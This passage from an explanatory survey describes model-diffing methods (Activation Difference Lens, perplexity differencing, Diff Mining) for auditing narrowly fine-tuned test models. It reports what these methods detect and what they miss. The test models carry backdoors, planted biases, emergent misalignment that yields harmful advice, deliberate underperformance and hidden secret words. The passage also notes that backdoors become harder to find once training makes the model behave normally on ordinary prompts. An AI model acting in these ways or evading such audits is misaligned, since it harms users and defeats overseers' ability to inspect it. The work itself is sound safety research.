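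Each bias affects answers only in its own context, but training had made the related words slightly more likely almost everywhere. Frequency therefore measured a weak, widespread change, whereas the trigger latent in the earlier example reflected a strong change confined to a few tokens.

The choice of text still mattered. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers didn't show up on English web text, but "color" ranked first on multilingual text. A bias about stating probabilities as odds showed up only on mathematics problems. Common words such as "for" and "to" also appeared on the list, at about the same frequency as "poetry", which was related to a real bias.

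The researchers could match tokens to biases because they had a list of all 52. Without that list, an auditor would learn that fine-tuning had involved Kotlin, but not that the model now believed reward models penalise a particular feature of the language.

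## Narrowly trained test models: large activation shifts that reveal the training topic

The Llama model with 52 planted biases favoured words like "Kotlin" and "chocolate" even on unrelated web text. Narrow fine-tuning, or training on a single topic or habit, often leaves a similar trace in the activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that the average activation shift over the first few tokens of unrelated text is usually enough to identify the topic. Researchers test many diffing methods on such models, so the finding also raises doubts about whether those methods would work on ordinary fine-tuning.

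### Decoding the average shift

The method is called the Activation Difference Lens. It works as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all texts. This gives one vector for each of the five positions.
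3. Decode each vector into a list of words.
4. Add a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

Averaging picks out changes that are the same in every text. Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant vector of length 1, plus a second vector of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction for each text. After averaging over 10,000 texts, the constant vector still has length 1, while the varying one has shrunk to about 10/√10,000 = 0.1. The method finds the most consistent change, which need not be the largest one on any single token. Changes tied to a behaviour that appears only in rare contexts would mostly disappear from the average.

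To decode the shifts, the team mainly used Patchscope, which gives the model a prompt of repeated words ("man" and "man", then "hello" and "hello") ending in a question mark. Patchscope replaces the activation at the question mark with the average shift, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word related to that shift. The team rescaled each shift to the length of a typical activation, then tried 30 multiples of it and had a language model choose the one that gave the most coherent words. The original length of the shift therefore doesn't affect the result.

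The team applied the method to 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| What the training taught | Training data | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One of five sets of false facts, such as bad tips for baking cakes | 40,000 synthetic documents | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports | 6 |
| Giving hints about a secret word without saying it | Guessing games | 6 |
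| A love of cats | Lists of numbers | 1 |

The decoded words included "Culinary" and "masterful" for the cake model based on Gemma 3 1B, and "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the best position related to the fine-tuning, depending on the group of models. The share was much lower when the team decoded either model's average activations instead of the difference. Steering with the shift made the answers resemble the training data. For example, the financial model responded to the request for a joke with an advertisement for high-growth stocks.

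Most of the 33 models used low-rank adapters. When the team retrained three models with full fine-tuning, the traces were slightly stronger. The traces also appeared at later token positions, up to the 128th, but were generally weaker there.

### An agent with and without the shifts

The team then gave the decoded words and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. A control agent saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts, but it could send up to 50 prompts of its own. A second language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

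| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded shifts and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Decoded shifts and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Access to the shifts helped the agent more than 50 prompts did, and it helped a weaker agent even more. With the shifts and five prompts, the weaker agent scored at least 2 on 97% of the models, while its control, with 50 prompts, scored at least 2 on 12%. The paper's claim that the shifts make an agent over 30 times better at identifying details is less certain, because it depends on the control's 1% success rate, which a few lucky guesses could have doubled.

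A grade of 2 is also easy to get. For a false fact about a company's productivity, the answer "business strategy" would be enough. For the misaligned models, an agent could get a 2 by naming medicine as the topic without noticing that the advice was harmful.

### Training topic or learned disposition

The misaligned models are the best test of whether the shift reveals a disposition as well as a topic. Using only the shifts, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of the six. For the other three, an auditor would have learned at most that the model had been trained on medicine, finance or sport. Similarly, an agent described the Gemma cake model as tuned for technical culinary instruction with scientific terminology. The description scored a 3, although it gave no hint that the baking tips were false.

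The model that loves cats, however, was trained only on numbers, so the shift could not have revealed cats as a topic of the data. Yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the decoded words, and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. The shift seems to contain whatever training has made constantly active, which can be a preference as well as a topic, though there was only one such model.

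#### Replacing the shift with the original value

To find out what the shift does, the team removed it and measured how well the fine-tuned model still predicted text. Both models read the same text. At every token, the team replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average shift δ̄ with the original model's component:

h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the fine-tuned activation, and P projects onto the direction of δ̄. In two dimensions, with δ̄ along the first axis, h = (1, 2) and h′ = (6, 3) give h̃ = (1, 3).

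The team did this for three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, each trained on three sets of false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement raised the prediction loss in every model, so the shift had been helping to predict them. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been making their predictions worse.

The team interprets this as overfitting. Every training document is about the same topic, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time, and the data contains no other text on which doing so would increase the loss.

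As a control, the team repeated the replacement with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. Arbitrary random directions would have been a weaker control, since later layers may hardly respond to them. The control replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma, they raised the loss on ordinary text about as much as replacing the real shift did, probably because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations so much that replacing any component did some harm.

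A consistent shift was therefore important for predicting the training documents. The test doesn't show whether it was also important for a model's tendency to state the false facts or give harmful advice, because it measured only prediction loss. The steering experiment doesn't show this either, because it used the fine-tuned models, which had already learned the behaviour. Steering the original models would have tested whether the shift is enough to produce the behaviour.

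### Mixing in ordinary data

If the trace comes from overfitting to one topic, more varied training data should weaken it. The team kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. It also measured how strongly each model's answers reflected the false facts, averaging three tests: a multiple-choice question, open-ended questions, and a comparison in which the model chose the more likely of a true and a false account.

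Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent's average score was above 2. With 80,000, steered answers were almost no closer to the training documents than unsteered ones, though a few relevant words remained in Qwen. The shift also had less effect in the models with the most web text, where replacing it raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents by only about half as much as before.

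In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level of the controls with only 4,000 web texts, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. Qwen and Gemma retained more of the belief. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

The misaligned models give clearer evidence that a weaker trace doesn't mean a safer model. When the team retrained them on bad advice mixed with unrelated conversations, the trace became weaker, although the agent with access to the shifts still did better than its control. The rate of misaligned answers depended much more on the subject of the advice than on whether the data were mixed, and mixing did not eliminate the misalignment.

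The team also tried subtracting the five average shifts from the middle layer's activations throughout fine-tuning, much as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. This weakened the trace only slightly, and the agent's grades fell for only one of three models. The models may have learned to represent the topic along other directions. Varying the data worked better, probably because it removed the reason to represent the topic all the time.

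### Broader fine-tuning leaves weaker traces

In another experiment, the team compared the fine-tuned models with the pretrained base models instead of the chat models, so the difference included all of chat tuning as well as the training on false facts. The agent did about as well as before, so the narrow training at the end had dominated the average shift.

The team tested chat tuning on its own by comparing the base and chat versions of three models. The words decoded from the shift did not clearly differ from those decoded from the controls. One exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where seven Chinese phrases counted as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition".

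Chat tuning changes how a model answers almost every request, while the cake documents mostly add false beliefs about one subject. Yet the cake documents would seem the more important change if judged by how readable the average shift is. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the method relies on finding words about a topic, and chat tuning has no single topic. The team also had to substitute another developer's training data for the real data when judging which words were relevant.

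Three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which other researchers had trained to answer questions about biomedical images, food or aerial photographs, fell in between. Their training examples were more varied than those in the narrow datasets, and the traces were faint. An agent that only read the shifts still did better than a control with 50 prompts. But when it could also send five prompts, it did no better than the controls. It couldn't send images, and it often mentioned the right answer at first, then lost track of it while questioning the models.

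### Ranking whole passages by perplexity

Perplexity differencing, a related method from 2026, uses the text that the models write. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 40 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

The method takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web text, computer code or other general sources. The fine-tuned model continues each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The method then calculates each passage's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, and ranks the passages by how much higher the reference model's perplexity is. Suppose a passage about freezing butter has a perplexity of 2 under the fine-tuned model and 40 under the reference, while a passage about football has 3 and 5. The butter passage ranks first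 because its difference is 38, compared with 2 for the football passage.

The method's developers tested it on 76 fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the first 10 or 100 passages revealed much about what the training had taught. The method often found a backdoor's behaviour without its trigger. When the backdoor produced a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first.

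These passages also revealed dispositions, which the average shifts often did not. In models with emergent misalignment, the top passages included harmful statements on subjects absent from the training data. Such a passage gives an auditor an example of the behaviour, whereas a word like "stocks" only gives the subject.

The original model worked best as the reference, but an unrelated model worked nearly as well. An auditing agent did better on AuditBench with either reference than with any earlier tool. If an unrelated reference is enough, these behaviours must stand out from ordinary text in general, not just from what the original model would have written.

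The failures resemble those of other size-based rankings. For one of the models trained to underperform deliberately on certain tests, the top passages showed only an overuse of double negatives, which the trainers had added as a distraction. For a model that assumes its user is a woman, like the one that Kempf and colleagues tested, none of the first 100 passages clearly revealed the assumption. Passages from the model trained to love cats mentioned them no more than usual, though one top-ranked passage described Qwen as designed to reflect the personality and interests of cats.

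The evidence on whether mixed training data would defeat this method is indirect. An agent using it found the hidden behaviour in 73% of AuditBench runs on average, with a near-perfect score on models trained on documents. It must therefore have done considerably worse on models trained on conversations, where half the conversations were ordinary. But the two groups also differ in whether training taught the model to describe its behaviour, so mixing may not be the reason.

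### Diff Mining on diluted training data

Diff Mining ranks tokens by how often they are among the 100 with the largest logit increases. Kocher and colleagues applied it to versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents and varying amounts of web text, from none to twice the amount of cake text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent that saw its tokens earned higher grades.

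The comparison somewhat favours Diff Mining because it used only the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which works less well than the Patchscope version. It also covered only one base model and one topic. But Diff Mining may also have done better because it can count tokens that remain unlikely, whereas the Activation Difference Lens needs the topic to stand out in a single average vector.

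The method also needs little data. On a model trained on half as much web text as cake text, it gave good results from about ten positions in each of a few hundred texts.

The tokens mostly reflect the topic and style of the training documents. For the cake model without added web text, "Technique" was the most frequent, appearing in the top 100 at 20.1% of positions, followed by "professionalism" at 17.4%. "Frozen", at 9.6%, may reflect the false tip about using butter straight from the freezer, but a reader who didn't already know the tip would be unlikely to guess it from that token. For the model with a preference for cats, "cats" was the most frequent, at 11.7%. For a model trained to keep the word "smile" secret, the top 20 included "selfies" and "photographs" but not "smile", presumably because training had suppressed it.

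Kocher and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. They tried it on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One group concerned baking and another concerned programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor would have to recognise this group as a side effect of how researchers had written the training data.

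As the share of web text mixed into the training data grew, pornographic and vulgar tokens often rose in the ranking. Kocher and colleagues suggest that chat tuning had suppressed such words and that further training on web text partly brought them back. More realistic training can therefore fill a ranking with real changes unrelated to the planted behaviour.

### How realistic the test models are

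*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* concludes that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. Real post-training combines many goals and kinds of data, so its effects should be weaker and more spread out. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without preventing the model from learning the intended behaviour.

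If this is right, a method that ranks changes by size can succeed on a test model because the training made one change unusually prominent. *Delta-Crosscoder* found the planted behaviour among its top three latents in narrowly fine-tuned models, and the GPT-4o models with persona latents were also narrowly fine-tuned. The steering results still hold for those models, but the latents might not rank as high after broader training.

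Easy test models also make it hard to compare methods. On the models that hide a secret word, *Delta-Crosscoder* and the Activation Difference Lens both received perfect scores, so the test couldn't show which was better.

Training a model to behave normally on ordinary prompts makes its training topic harder to identify. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the Activation Difference Lens at every layer, and also combined it with a lens similar to the one they used on weight changes. Both versions missed most of their better-hidden backdoors.

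Other researchers have found further problems with existing test models. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* evaluates AuditBench models, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters, and concludes that their behaviour is unnatural in ways that make them unrealistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests how much the training method matters by using several methods to teach the same habits, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. The experiments vary the type of training, whether ordinary data make up half of the mixture, and whether the habit is taught during the main post-training or afterwards. The paper concludes that how easily researchers can interpret a test model depends strongly on how it was trained. A diffing method's success rate therefore depends partly on how the test models were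 built.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to build better test models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns against mixing in chat data arbitrarily. It reports that two models can show a planted behaviour equally often even when one has lost much of its ability to hold a conversation. It recommends training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate, then merging the fine-tuned weights back towards the originals. The two papers don't directly contradict each other on mixing, because the experiments on false facts used web text, not conversations.

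Merging makes the whole weight change smaller. At least when the change is small, this mostly shortens the activation shift rather than changing its direction. The Activation Difference Lens rescales the shift before decoding it, so merging alone may leave the trace readable.
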